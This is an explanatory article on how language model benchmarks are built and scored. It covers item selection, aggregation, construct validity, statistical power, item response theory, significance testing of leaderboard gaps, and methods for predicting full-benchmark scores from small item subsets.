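# Design choices in language model benchmarks: how size, scope, updating and adversarial construction shape results

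## What goes into a language model benchmark?

A language model benchmark is a set of test items with a scoring rule. Researchers use benchmarks to measure and compare language models, which take in text and generate text in reply. *BetterBench* (2024), by Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, also requires that a community of researchers adopt the dataset and metric as a shared way of comparing methods. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) points out that claims that a model is state of the art are almost always claims about these scores. Policymakers rely on benchmarks too, and *BetterBench* gives Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act as an example.

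The basic method is older than language models. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes it roughly as splitting the data into a training set and a test set, allowing any use of the training set, and ranking the models on the test set. Language models, however, learn from a large part of the web before anyone tests them, so many benchmarks now supply little more than a test set, and their builders can't control what a model has already been trained on.

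### From source to leaderboard

A benchmark has five parts: items, answer keys, a metric, an aggregation rule and a claim about ability. Each item is a question or task paired with an answer key, which is either the correct answer or an automatic test that a correct answer must pass.

Much of MMLU, the best-known multiple-choice benchmark, consists of questions that students gathered from free online sources, including practice material for the US medical licensing examination (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020, *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*). For example, a student compiling a test of business mathematics might find this question in a lecturer's online practice quiz: "A shop cuts the price of a coat by 20%, then cuts the reduced price by a further 10%. What share of the original price does the buyer pay?" The student would then write down four options (68%, 70%,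 72% and 78%) and mark 72% as the correct answer.

The questions are then checked. A reviewer might rework the sum and confirm the answer key. Some builders also reject questions that existing models can answer, which would rule out the coat question. For *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a benchmark of 2,500 public questions by subject experts, contributors had to try each question on several leading models and could submit it only if the models failed to solve it. The organisers logged over 70,000 attempts. About 13,000 questions went on to reviewers with graduate degrees, who refined them in one round and chose among them in another.

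If the coat question stays in the benchmark, the model receives it as part of a prompt, and the metric scores the response, here 1 for "72%" and 0 for anything else. A model that guesses among four options will score about 25%, so the useful part of the scale starts there. The wording and format of the prompt also affect the score. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) report that the same model's accuracy on the same test can vary from 30% to 80% depending on the details of prompting.

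The aggregation rule then combines the item scores, and the choice of rule can change which model ranks first. Suppose a benchmark has 900 arithmetic items and 100 items on contract law. Model A gets 90% of the arithmetic and 50% of the law right, while model B gets 85% and 80%. A leads by 86.0% to 84.5% if every item counts equally, but B leads by 82.5% to 70% if both subjects count equally. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), a suite of nine language tasks, weights each task equally. HELM, built by Liang and colleagues, ranks models by mean win rate, which *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) describes as a model's average rate of wins over all the test scenarios. Under that rule, a model's score depends partly on which other models are in the comparison.

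Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, reduce benchmark evaluation to three functions: selecting the items, scoring the responses and aggregating the scores. Ordinary accuracy is the special case in which the evaluator selects every item, scores each response 0 or 1 and takes the mean.

The last component is the claim someone draws from the score, for example that model A is good at business reasoning because the leaderboard shows 86.0. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, distinguish the *task*, a skill that researchers want a model to show, from the *benchmark*, which ties that skill to one dataset and one metric. They add that nobody has a general way to prove that a benchmark faithfully measures its task. Construct validity is the usual name for the degree to which a score reflects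 the ability in question. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles from leading conferences, warns that when construct validity is low, a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading.

A benchmark score can misrepresent ability when items contain artifacts, which are unintended cues that give away the answer. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a task that asked models to name a shape from its drawing commands. Three "L" commands always meant "triangle", so a model could answer without any geometry. Benchmark builders can look for such cues by hiding the part of an item that a solver should need. The GLUE team did this with a small diagnostic set in which a system must decide whether one sentence follows from another. They trained two simple classifiers on other data to guess the label from the second sentence alone. On the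 diagnostic set, these scored 32.7% and 36.4%, close to chance for three labels. The test rules out giveaway cues in the second sentence alone, but not other kinds of artifact.

Contamination occurs when a model's training data contains test items or close variants of them. The lecturer's quiz was on the web before the student found it, so a model may simply have memorized "72%". *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) treats both artifacts and contamination as sources of score variation unrelated to the ability being tested.

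### Four choices and what they can change

Benchmark designers must choose a benchmark's size and scope (the range of tasks, subjects, languages and formats). They must also decide whether to update it and whether to select items because current models fail them, which is called adversarial construction. These choices can change the models' scores and ranking, the trend over time, and the conclusions readers draw.

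The invented test shows how these choices affect results. With only 100 items, each is worth one percentage point, so a lucky guess can reorder two close models. More law questions would have put model B ahead on the plain average. If the student replaces the items every year, a rise from 60% to 70% may mean better models or easier questions. If the student discards every question that a chosen model gets right, that model's score drops towards zero without any change in the model, so the score alone doesn't show whether the subject is hard or the questions were selected to be hard. *Humanity's Last Exam* acknowledges that its low launch scores were partly by design, and warns that small movements near zero are weak evidence of progress.

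### How the choices became contested

GLUE appeared in 2018. Its builders combined nine existing English datasets, kept some of the test answers private and averaged the results into a single score. They hoped to reward systems that share knowledge across tasks. Their best system at launch did poorly in absolute terms, but scores soon rose. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) reports that the early language models GPT and BERT scored 72.8 and 80.2, and that by July 2019 the best system scored 88.4, above the estimate of 87.1 for non-expert people. The benchmark had no headroom left, meaning the distance between the best current score and the highest score that a benchmark can validly give.

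SuperGLUE replaced GLUE and came from the same team. They publicly called for tasks that were beyond current systems but that most college-educated English speakers could solve, and received about 30 proposals. The final suite had eight tasks, two of them carried over from GLUE. Bowman, who worked on both suites, later recalled with Dahl that the builders had to exclude the large majority of submissions because BERT already matched or beat a majority vote of crowdworkers. In the original account, Wang and colleagues also cite licensing problems, complicated formats, and tasks that people did badly at without extensive training. But the cases they document support Bowman and Dahl's main point. On one paraphrase task, BERT scored 91.9% against 84% for people, although Wang and colleagues call their human baselines conservative. The final suite left a gap of nearly 20 points between the best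 baseline and people. By 2021, Bowman and Dahl judged all eight tasks effectively saturated, meaning that scores were near the ceiling and no longer distinguished the best models.

Researchers also disagreed about what scores on GLUE and SuperGLUE could show. The suites have nine and eight tasks respectively, all in English, which is a weak basis for general claims. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) observed that their builders had presented both as general-purpose evaluations of language understanding, and that the field had come to treat them as a general marker of progress.

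Some benchmarks widened their scope. MMLU covered 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, with 14,079 test questions. It gave models at most a handful of worked examples instead of a training set. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, compared with an estimated 89.8% for experts, and by January 2025 leading models scored above 90%. BIG-bench gathered over 200 tasks, of which its "Hard" subset kept 23. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) lists the selection criteria for the subset, one of which excluded any task where the best reported model beat the average human rater. Models later passed 90% on the subset, and Kazemi and colleagues replaced all 23 tasks with harder ones.

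HELM widened the scope of evaluation by using seven kinds of measure, including accuracy, calibration and toxicity, across 16 core scenarios. Before HELM, models had been tested on an average of 17.9% of those scenarios, and some prominent models had no scenario in common. Liang and colleagues raised the average to 96.0% by testing 30 models under the same conditions. They described HELM as a "living benchmark" to which new scenarios would be added over time.

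Later benchmarks used harder material, either from experts, as in Humanity's Last Exam, or from real work. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) took bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects and asked models to change the code. The answer key is a set of software tests, at least one of which must fail before the human programmer's fix and pass after it. This and other requirements cut about 90,000 candidate code changes to 2,294 items. Such benchmarks now commonly test agents, which are models that work through a task in a software environment over many steps. The best model at launch resolved 1.96% of the SWE-bench issues, and the models first reported on Humanity's Last Exam scored between 2.7% and 13.4%. These figures date from 2023 and early 2025 and are no guide to how current models perform.

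*The Benchmark Ceiling* describes a recurring sequence: models solve the easy items, then the hard ones, and the benchmark is eventually retired or gamed. Each new benchmark is partly an attempt to fix the previous one, and builders have disagreed about what needed fixing.

### Bowman and Dahl's four criteria

The most useful statement of what a repair should achieve is still Bowman and Dahl's, which sets four criteria.

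- **Validity.** If one system clearly outscores another, that should be strong evidence that it is better at the task. The items must therefore cover the full range of language and behaviour that the task involves, and be free enough of artifacts that no shortcut leads to near-human scores.
- **Reliable annotation.** The answer keys should be right. Careless labels and vague guidelines are the obvious threats, but reasonable people also disagree: does "Ed ate a burrito" entail "Ed ate a sandwich"? A model that has learned how annotators usually vote on such items can outscore any one annotator without understanding more.
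- **Statistical power.** The test should be large enough and hard enough to reveal any difference between two models that matters.
- **Disincentives for biased models.** Of two otherwise equal models, the benchmark should favour the one without harmful social biases. Since no single dataset can guarantee this, Bowman and Dahl suggest separate bias tests alongside the main score.

They wrote about models that learn a task from labelled examples, and explicitly excluded the use of only a few examples. Their criteria still apply fairly well to current benchmarks. They also argue that picking items because models fail them does not meet these criteria, which is a more controversial view.

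### The item response curve

Much of the history above comes down to the distance between the difficulty of the items and the ability of the models. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, puts this in a formula. Hofmann and colleagues use the following version:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

P is the probability that a model answers the item correctly. θ (theta) is the model's ability. The item's difficulty, b, is on the same scale as ability, and a model with θ = b has an even chance of success. The item's discrimination, a, is a positive number that sets how steeply P rises as ability passes b. Plotted against θ, P traces an S-shaped item response curve. For a = 1.5, a rise in ability from 0 to 1 has these effects:

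| Item difficulty (b) | P at ability 0 | P at ability 1 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (easy) | 98.9% | 99.8% | 0.9 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 81.8% | 31.8 |
| 3 (hard) | 1.1% | 4.7% | 3.6 |

The model improves by the same amount in every row, but only the item of difficulty 0 shows it clearly. An item therefore gives much information only about models whose ability is near its difficulty, and a benchmark full of items far below or far above the current models' ability will barely show a real improvement. The standard measure of this information is a²P(1 − P), which peaks where θ equals b. For a model of ability 0, one item of difficulty 0 gives about as much information as 23 items of difficulty −3. When Hofmann and colleagues simulated a model's training on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, the most informative items shifted from very easy ones at the start of training to very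 difficult ones at the end.

The curve is a simplification, and its parameters are less reliable than they look. Researchers estimate a and b from the answers of existing models, so an item that none of those models solved gets the maximum difficulty, whether it is slightly or far beyond their ability. Discrimination may not even be a property of the underlying question. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared discrimination estimates for the same mathematics items in different languages and found an average correlation of only about 0.10.

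A single θ also doesn't capture everything about a model. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) adds a term for the fit between a particular model and a particular item, because different items systematically favour different models. Earlier results on SWE-bench hinted at this. In one setting, two models resolved 110 and 91 issues, but the stronger model resolved only 42% of the issues that the weaker one did.

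## How many items does a benchmark need?

The number of items a benchmark needs depends on how small a difference it has to detect. A model that scores 80% on 100 items could easily score 76% or 84% on another 100 of the same kind, so a three-point lead on a test of that size is weak evidence that one model is better. Builders can use standard statistical formulas for this uncertainty to work out in advance how many items to write.

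### The standard error of a score

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) treats a benchmark's items as a random sample from a larger, hypothetical population of similar items. The aim is to measure the model's accuracy on that whole population, which the benchmark score estimates. Someone who cared only about the items in the benchmark would need no statistics because, as Kotawala (2026) notes in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, the gap between two models on a fixed set of items is a fixed number.

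Suppose the model would answer a share p of the population correctly. Its score on one random item is then 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p. The average is p, and the variance (the average squared distance from p) is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Variances of independent items add up, so the number of correct answers on n items has variance np(1 − p). Turning that number into an accuracy means dividing by n, which divides the variance by n². The standard error is the square root of what remains:

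SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

A score of 80% on 100 items has a standard error of 4 points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 72% to 88%. With 1,000 items, the standard error falls to 1.3 points and the interval runs from 77.5% to 82.5%. Halving the standard error requires four times as many items.

### Comparing two models on the same items

Suppose model A scores 82% and model B 80%, each on its own sample of 1,000 items. The standard error of the difference is √(SE_A² + SE_B²), or about 1.75 points. The 95% interval for A's lead therefore runs from −1.4 to +5.4 points, so B might well be the better model.

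Usually, though, both models answer the same items, and an item that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. The variance of the difference is then Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B), where the covariance measures how much the two models succeed and fail together. With right-or-wrong scoring, items that both models get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference. The variance per item is therefore d − δ², where d is the share of items that exactly one model gets right and δ is the difference in accuracy. If only A is right on 6% of the items and only B on 4%, the standard error falls to 1.0 point, and the interval for A's lead now runs from just above zero to 4.0 points.

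The standard significance test for this situation is McNemar's test, which uses only the items where the models disagree. If the models were equally good, each of those items would be equally likely to favor either model. A split of 60 to 40 is just uneven enough to be statistically significant at the conventional 5% level.

Kotawala measured the benefit of pairing on 40 comparisons between five small open models on four benchmarks. The paired test needed fewer items in every case, by a median factor of 2.15. Evaluators need no extra data to use it, provided that they keep the result for each item and not only the total.

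### Why related items count for less

The formulas above assume that every item is an independent draw. Many benchmarks instead ask several questions about one passage, or take many tasks from one software project. A model that misreads a passage will probably miss several of the questions on it, so ten questions on one passage give less information than ten questions on ten passages. Survey statisticians express the loss as a design effect:

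design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of items per group, and ρ (rho), the intraclass correlation, measures how similar the results within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the number of independent items that would provide the same precision. With ten questions per passage and a ρ of 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, so 1,000 questions provide the same precision as about 270 independent ones.

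Precision can fall sharply when many questions share a passage. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages. The standard error was 0.44 when the questions were treated as independent and 1.34 after accounting for grouping, which makes the test about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions. On RACE-H, another reading test, the correction raised the standard error by only a tenth.

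Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, held the number of problems fixed and varied only their sources. The problems came from GSM-Symbolic, which turns school mathematics questions into templates and generates many variants of each. When Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems from 100 different templates, a small model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. When the 100 problems came from only ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. Drawing tasks from only a few software projects reduced precision much less. On SWE-bench Verified, 40 tasks from two projects gave about as precise a score as 26 tasks drawn at random.

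This is hard to correct for afterwards if a test has very few groups, because the test then contains little evidence about how much groups differ. Qiu found that with two software projects, the usual remedy of resampling whole groups produced nominal 95% intervals that contained the true score only 53% of the time. Estimating ρ from other models' earlier results on the same benchmark raised that to about 95%.

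### Power and Miller's formula

A builder also needs to know the test's power, which is the probability that it will detect a true difference. Researchers conventionally aim for 80%. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference that a test of a given size will detect with that power.

Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, calculated how often a test would detect the 6%-to-4% split above. With 500 items, the real two-point difference would reach significance only about a quarter of the time. With 2,000 items, the power would be nearly 80%. Low power also exaggerates the differences that do reach significance, because on a small test only an unusually large gap can do so. With 500 items, they calculated, significant results would overstate the true difference by a factor of 1.9 on average.

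Miller's formula gives the number of independent questions a comparison needs:

n = (z_{α/2} + z_β)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

- n is the number of questions, which both models answer.
- α is the accepted risk of declaring a difference when there is none, usually 5%.
- β is the accepted risk of missing a real difference. It is 20% for a power of 80%.
- z_{α/2} and z_β are the points that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α/2 and β. For the usual choices they are 1.96 and 0.84, and the squared sum is about 7.85.
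- δ is the minimum detectable effect, as a fraction (0.03 for three points).
- ω² (omega squared) is the variance, from question to question, of the difference between the two models' expected scores. A model's expected score on a question is its average over many attempts.
- σ_A² and σ_B² measure the luck in a single answer: how much each model's score on the same question varies from one attempt to the next, averaged over the questions.
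- K_A and K_B are the numbers of answers sampled from each model per question.

Sampling more answers per question reduces only the randomness in the answers. In Miller's example, with 198 questions, ω² = 1/9 and σ_A² = σ_B² = 1/6, raising the number of answers per question from 1 to 10 cuts the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. But ω² should be 1/12, because the example assumes that expected scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.5 between the models. The corrected figures are 12.9 and 6.8 points. Even unlimited resampling couldn't bring the minimum detectable effect below about 5.7 points, because resampling doesn't change ω². Only adding questions can lower that limit.

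Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, to reduce noise in benchmark scores. If a model answers a true-or-false question correctly 60% of the time, at temperature zero it will answer correctly every time, and it will always fail a question it used to get right 40% of the time. Lowering the temperature to zero therefore removes the randomness within questions but increases the differences between them. In Miller's example, the variance between questions triples.

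Miller also suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions, based on a calculation that 969 are enough to detect a three-point difference. That calculation leaves out random variation in the model's answers, which is realistic only if the evaluator can read the model's probabilities directly or sample each question many times. With one sampled answer per question and the corrected ω², the same formula gives about 3,600 questions.

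### From 80% to 81%, and from 98% to 98.1%

As models improve, the differences between them shrink. Bowman and Dahl compare an improvement from 80% to 81% with one from 98% to 98.1%. Both remove 5% of the remaining errors. They write that a few thousand items are enough to detect the first improvement and, citing Card and colleagues, that the second takes "two orders of magnitude more evaluation data".

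When each model is tested on a separate sample of items, the variances for scores of 80% and 81% add up to 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.81 × 0.19 = 0.3139. Multiplying this by 7.85 and dividing by the squared difference, 0.01², gives about 24,600 items per model. For 98% and 98.1%, the variances add up to only 0.0382, but the difference is just 0.001, so the same calculation gives about 300,000 items per model, or 12 times as many.

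If both models answer the same items, the calculation needs the share on which they disagree. Card and colleagues estimated this from the predictions of ten strong models on the GLUE tasks:

agreement = 0.4142 + 0.5819 × (lower accuracy) − 0.4662 × (difference in accuracy)

This predicts that two models with accuracies of 80% and 81% will disagree on 12.5% of the items, and that two models with accuracies of 98% and 98.1% will disagree on 1.6%. If d is the share of items on which the models disagree and δ is the difference in their accuracies, the formula n = 7.85 × (d − δ²) / δ² gives 9,800 items for the first pair and 126,000 for the second.

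| Assumption | Items for 80% vs 81% | Items for 98% vs 98.1% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate samples | 24,600 | 300,000 | 12 |
| Same items, disagreement as Card and colleagues predict | 9,800 | 126,000 | 13 |
| Same items, disagreement fixed at 12.5% | 9,800 | 981,000 | 100 |

The last row probably explains Bowman and Dahl's figure. The difference is ten times smaller, and because the formula squares it, the test must be 100 times larger if nothing else changes. But the disagreement can't stay at 12.5%, because two models with error rates of 2% and 1.9% can disagree on at most 3.9% of the items. They reach that limit if they never both get the same item wrong, and the test would then need about 306,000 items.

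The predicted disagreement near the ceiling is uncertain. Rounding the coefficients to two decimals, as Card and colleagues do in their text, raises the second requirement to about 173,000 and the ratio to 17, which is still far from 100. A simple rule gives nearly the same answer. To detect a given percentage cut in errors, a test must contain roughly the same number of errors whatever the error rate, so when the rate falls from 20% to 2%, the test must be about ten times larger.

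Bowman and Dahl are right that better models need larger tests, but they overstate the increase by a factor of about eight. Their starting figure of 3,000 items is also optimistic, because it is enough to distinguish 80% accuracy from 81% only if the two models' results differ on fewer than 4% of the items.

### What current benchmarks can detect

The table applies the same calculation to benchmarks in use in 2026. It assumes independent items, one answer per item, 80% power, and two models with scores on either side of 50%, where scores vary most. For models that answer the same items, it uses Kotawala's median saving of 2.15.

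| Benchmark | Content | Items | Detectable difference, separate samples (points) | Detectable difference, same items (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, one paper | school competition mathematics | 15 | 46 | – |
| WorkBuddy Bench, office subset | office tasks for agents | 50 | 27 | 18 |
| MLE-bench | machine learning competitions | 75 | 22 | 15 |
| FrontierMath | very hard mathematics | about 300 | 11 | 8 |
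| SWE-bench Verified | software issues, selected by human reviewers | 500 | 8.8 | 6.0 |
| SWE-bench, full test set | software issues | 2,294 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | expert questions | 2,500 | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | harder version of MMLU | 12,032 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| MMLU | questions in 57 subjects | 14,042 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

These figures are rough. The smallest detectable difference is lower for models that agree more often than Kotawala's, and higher when items are related. Still, developers often advertise leads of one or two points, which are too small to detect reliably on most of these benchmarks. Small leads are even harder to detect on subsets. FrontierMath, for example, has 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems.

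Small test sets were already a problem before the current benchmarks. Card and colleagues found that papers claiming a new best result on MRPC, the paraphrase task in GLUE, reported an average improvement of 0.63 points. With MRPC's 1,725 test items, the minimum detectable effect was 1.62 points. They estimated that only 46% of the claimed improvements in their sample of GLUE papers came from comparisons with adequate statistical power.

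Larger tests cost more to write and run. Expert-written items are particularly expensive, which is why the hardest benchmarks tend to be small. Evaluators can save on running costs by running just the most informative items, but that doesn't help a builder who starts with only 75.

### Intervals for very small tests

The usual confidence interval relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent scores approximately follows a normal distribution. With few items, this approximation is unreliable. A model that solves all 15 problems on an AIME paper has an estimated standard error of √(1 × 0 / 15) = 0, so the formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%.

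Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue that evaluators should stop using confidence intervals based on the central limit theorem for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. They simulated tests of 3 to 100 items and counted how often the intervals contained the model's true accuracy, which they knew in advance. At 100 items, nominal 95% intervals contained it 92.5% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues call this kind of shortfall "fairly catastrophic", which seems too strong for a loss of 2.5 percentage points. Their argument is much stronger for smaller tests and for scores near 0% or 100%. They also found that Miller's correction for grouped questions gives unreliable intervals on small tests.

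They recommend replacing the normal-approximation interval with either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, each of which takes a line or two of code. The Wilson interval contains every true accuracy that a normal-approximation test wouldn't reject when the standard error is calculated from that accuracy instead of from the score. The Bayesian interval starts from a uniform prior, under which all accuracies from 0 to 1 are equally likely. After c correct and w wrong answers, the accuracy has a Beta(1 + c, 1 + w) distribution, and the interval covers its middle 95%. For 15 correct answers out of 15, the Wilson interval runs from 80% to 100% and the Bayesian one from 79% to 99.8%.

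The exact version of McNemar's test can compare two models on a small test by calculating the coin-toss probabilities directly. If the models disagree on five items and all five go to the same model, the chance of a split that one-sided is 2 in 32, or 6.25%, which is not significant at the 5% level. Significance requires at least six disagreements, so on a 15-item test a lead of less than 40 percentage points cannot be significant.

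### How many leaderboard gaps survive a test

Several studies from 2026 applied significance tests to published rankings. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, tested the MMLU scores of nine models from 2024 and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, of 0.8 to 1.3 points, were not significant. Nine models form 36 pairs, and with that many tests a few will pass by luck, so Chandrahas applied a stricter threshold. Without this correction for multiple comparisons, all three gaps would have been significant. A paired test might well have confirmed some of them, but Chandrahas had only the total scores and couldn't run one.

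Kotawala had item-level results for the ten leading models on a public MMLU-Pro leaderboard. Four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models were too small for a test of 12,032 items to detect with 80% power, which is a stricter standard than significance. All four were below 0.9 points, but gaps of similar size could require very different numbers of items. Detecting the 0.91-point gap between seventh and eighth place would have taken 4,628 items, while the 0.86-point gap between eighth and ninth needed about 13,000 because those two models disagreed on many more items.

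When Kotawala treated MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects as groups of related items, six of the nine gaps between models were too small for the benchmark to resolve reliably. For example, detecting the 6.6-point gap between fourth and fifth place would take only 432 independent items, but because the lead came largely from a few subjects, the correction raised the requirement to 13,621. The correction is needed for claims about how models compare on other subjects, but not for claims about which model is better on these 14.

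The clearest failure to separate top entries is on SWE-bench Verified. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied the exact McNemar test to neighbouring entries in the top thirty, using July 2026 leaderboard data on submissions from 2023 to 2025. None of the 29 pairs differed significantly, and the smallest p-value was 0.545. The two leaders had each solved 396 of the 500 tasks. The median gap between neighbours was one task, although in the median pair there were 61 tasks that only one of the two entries solved.

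Neighbouring entries are the hardest to separate, and when thirty entries lie within 8.8 points, most gaps between neighbours must be tiny. Of the 435 pairs in the top thirty, 194 differed significantly before correction for multiple comparisons and 41 after it. The leaderboard can therefore separate some entries near the top of the group from some near the bottom, but it can't support an exact order. A non-significant difference also doesn't show that two entries are equally good.

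On the full SWE-bench test set of 2,294 tasks, McNemar's test separated 14 of 23 pairs of models with neighbouring ranks. Both the larger number of tasks and the much wider range of ability, with scores from 0.2% to 52.6%, helped. Liu and colleagues also rescored the top thirty models on SWE-bench Verified after dropping tasks that the leading twenty had all solved or all failed. This widened the range of scores from 8.8 to 18.7 points, but the test still separated none of the 29 neighbouring pairs, because it already ignores tasks on which two models agree.

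Adding more tasks of the same kind would be expensive. For the ten leading pairs, leaving out two exact ties, Liu and colleagues estimate that a significant difference would typically require about 26,000 tasks. With that many tasks, the difference would just reach significance if the observed pattern held, and 80% power would take about twice as many. The estimate also leaves out variation between runs. In five cases where a team submitted the same combination of model and surrounding software more than once, the results differed by 13 to 116 tasks, although the teams may have changed the software between submissions.

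### What more items cannot repair

A larger sample gives a more precise estimate for the population it comes from, but it doesn't help if that is the wrong population. Suppose a benchmark builder's collection method can reach only 40% of the tasks that matter. Model A leads by 2 points on those, and model B leads by 3 points on the rest. Over all the tasks, B is ahead by 0.4 × (−2) + 0.6 × 3 = 1 point. Adding items by the same method will only narrow the confidence interval around A's 2-point lead.

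Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that seven excluded between 20% and 99.97% of the units they could have covered. These benchmarks test link prediction, recommendation and document retrieval, so the percentages don't apply directly to benchmarks for general-purpose language models. For one benchmark, Li could restore the excluded material and score the models again. One of 15 pairs of models changed order on the main metric but not on a different one, and a single reversal in 15 comparisons could be chance. Exclusion on this scale is evidently common, but this is weak evidence that it often changes rankings.

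An average can also hide differences in how models rank across the parts of a benchmark. Oh (2026), in *Position*, compared leading models on ten leaderboards from language, vision and other fields. A lead counted as fragile if it was small relative to its variation across tasks, if the leader won on at most 60% of the tasks, or if removing at most a fifth of the tasks could reverse it. More than half of the leads were fragile by this standard, which is demanding because a lead has to pass all three checks. But on MMLU the share of fragile leads was about the same with 7 subjects as with all 57, so adding subjects of the same kind didn't make the leads more consistent.

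## Can a few chosen items replace a full benchmark?

A hundred well-chosen items can predict a model's score on a 14,000-item benchmark to within about two points, if the model resembles those whose results were used to choose the items. When a new model is better than all of those models, most methods of choosing items predict its score less accurately than a random sample does.

Evaluators want smaller benchmarks because full ones are expensive to run. Testing one model on HELM takes over 4,000 hours of GPU time, or more than $10,000 in fees if the model is behind a paid API, according to *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024). Developers also repeat the same tests many times to follow a model through training or to compare prompts. Agents cost even more to test because each task is a long session of reasoning and tool use. Benchmarks where agents operate a computer also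 require evaluators to manage the virtual machines the agents work in, according to *cua-speedrun* (2026).

An evaluator can give every model the same subset of items or choose items for each model during the test. Both approaches have to estimate the full-benchmark score better than a random sample does, and a random sample needs no information about past models. If a model scores 70% on the full benchmark, its score on 100 random items will differ from that by 3.7 points on average.

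### How 100 items stand in for 14,000

Maia Polo and colleagues built fixed subsets. For MMLU, their method has five steps.

1. **Collect past results.** A public ranking of open models, the Open LLM Leaderboard, supplied item-by-item results for 395 models. Three quarters of the models served to build the subset and the rest to test it.
2. **Fit an item response curve to every item.** The version here is P = 1 / (1 + exp(−α·θ + β)). Ability θ is a list of several numbers instead of one, α sets how much the item draws on each of them, and β sets how hard the item is.
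3. **Cluster the items.** Each item's α and β serve as its coordinates, and a standard algorithm sorts the items into 100 groups. Items in one group need similar abilities and are about equally hard.
4. **Keep one item per group.** The item nearest the centre of its group becomes an anchor item, with a weight equal to the group's share of the benchmark. An anchor for 280 of 14,000 items has a weight of 2%.
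5. **Run the new model on the anchors and predict its full score.**

The prediction is a weighted average of two estimates. The first is the weighted share of anchors that the model gets right. For the second, the evaluator works out θ from the same answers and uses the curves to calculate the model's chance of success on each remaining item. The first estimate gets more weight when there are many anchors or when the curves predicted past models' results badly.

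For the most recent quarter of the models, the average error on MMLU was just under two points. In a separate test on randomly chosen models, the error exceeded four points only once, for an extremely weak model.

These figures are for models from early 2024. The recent models in the MMLU test came out within about three weeks of each other, so the test provides little evidence of how the method would handle a large jump in ability. Maia Polo and colleagues warned that rapid progress could cause errors and advised refitting the curves and anchors with newer models. An average error of two points is also larger than some gaps between adjacent models in Chandrahas's MMLU ranking.

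### Fisher information

To choose items for each model, evaluators use Fisher information, a²P(1 − P), which is the squared slope of the item response curve divided by the variance of a single right-or-wrong answer. The slope, aP(1 − P), is how fast the chance of success, P, changes with ability. The variance, P(1 − P), reflects how much luck affects the answer.

Both quantities are largest when the model has an even chance of success, but the slope counts twice, which is why the information peaks there. Information from independent items adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total. For items with a discrimination of 1.5, this gives:

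| Distance between ability and difficulty | Information per item | Standard error from 50 items | Items needed for a standard error of 0.19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.563 | 0.19 | 50 |
| 1 | 0.336 | 0.24 | 84 |
| 2 | 0.102 | 0.44 | 277 |
| 3 | 0.024 | 0.90 | 1,150 |

Fifty items at the right difficulty measure a model's ability better than a thousand that are far too easy or far too hard. But the right difficulty differs from model to model, which is the argument against giving every model the same fixed subset.

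### Choosing items during the test

Hofmann and colleagues apply this in Fluid Benchmarking, a method borrowed from computerized exams that adjust to each student. They first fit curves to the results of 102 earlier models. Every new model starts with the same item. After each answer, the program re-estimates the model's ability and picks the unused item with the most Fisher information at that estimate, so a correct answer usually leads to a harder item. The final score is the estimated ability, not the percentage correct.

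They tested the method on saved versions, or checkpoints, of six language models at different stages of training. To measure validity, they used a model's result on one benchmark to predict its rank on another that tests the same ability, and counted how many places the prediction was off. To measure variance, they added up all the ups and downs in a model's score between checkpoints and divided by its overall change. A steady climb would give a value of about 1. With 100 items per benchmark, the averages were:

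| Method | Rank error (places) | Variation during training |
|---|---|---|
| Random items, percentage correct | 16.9 | 19.8 |
| Random items, estimated ability | 10.6 | 17.8 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 9.8 | 30.5 |
| Fluid Benchmarking | 8.7 | 6.1 |

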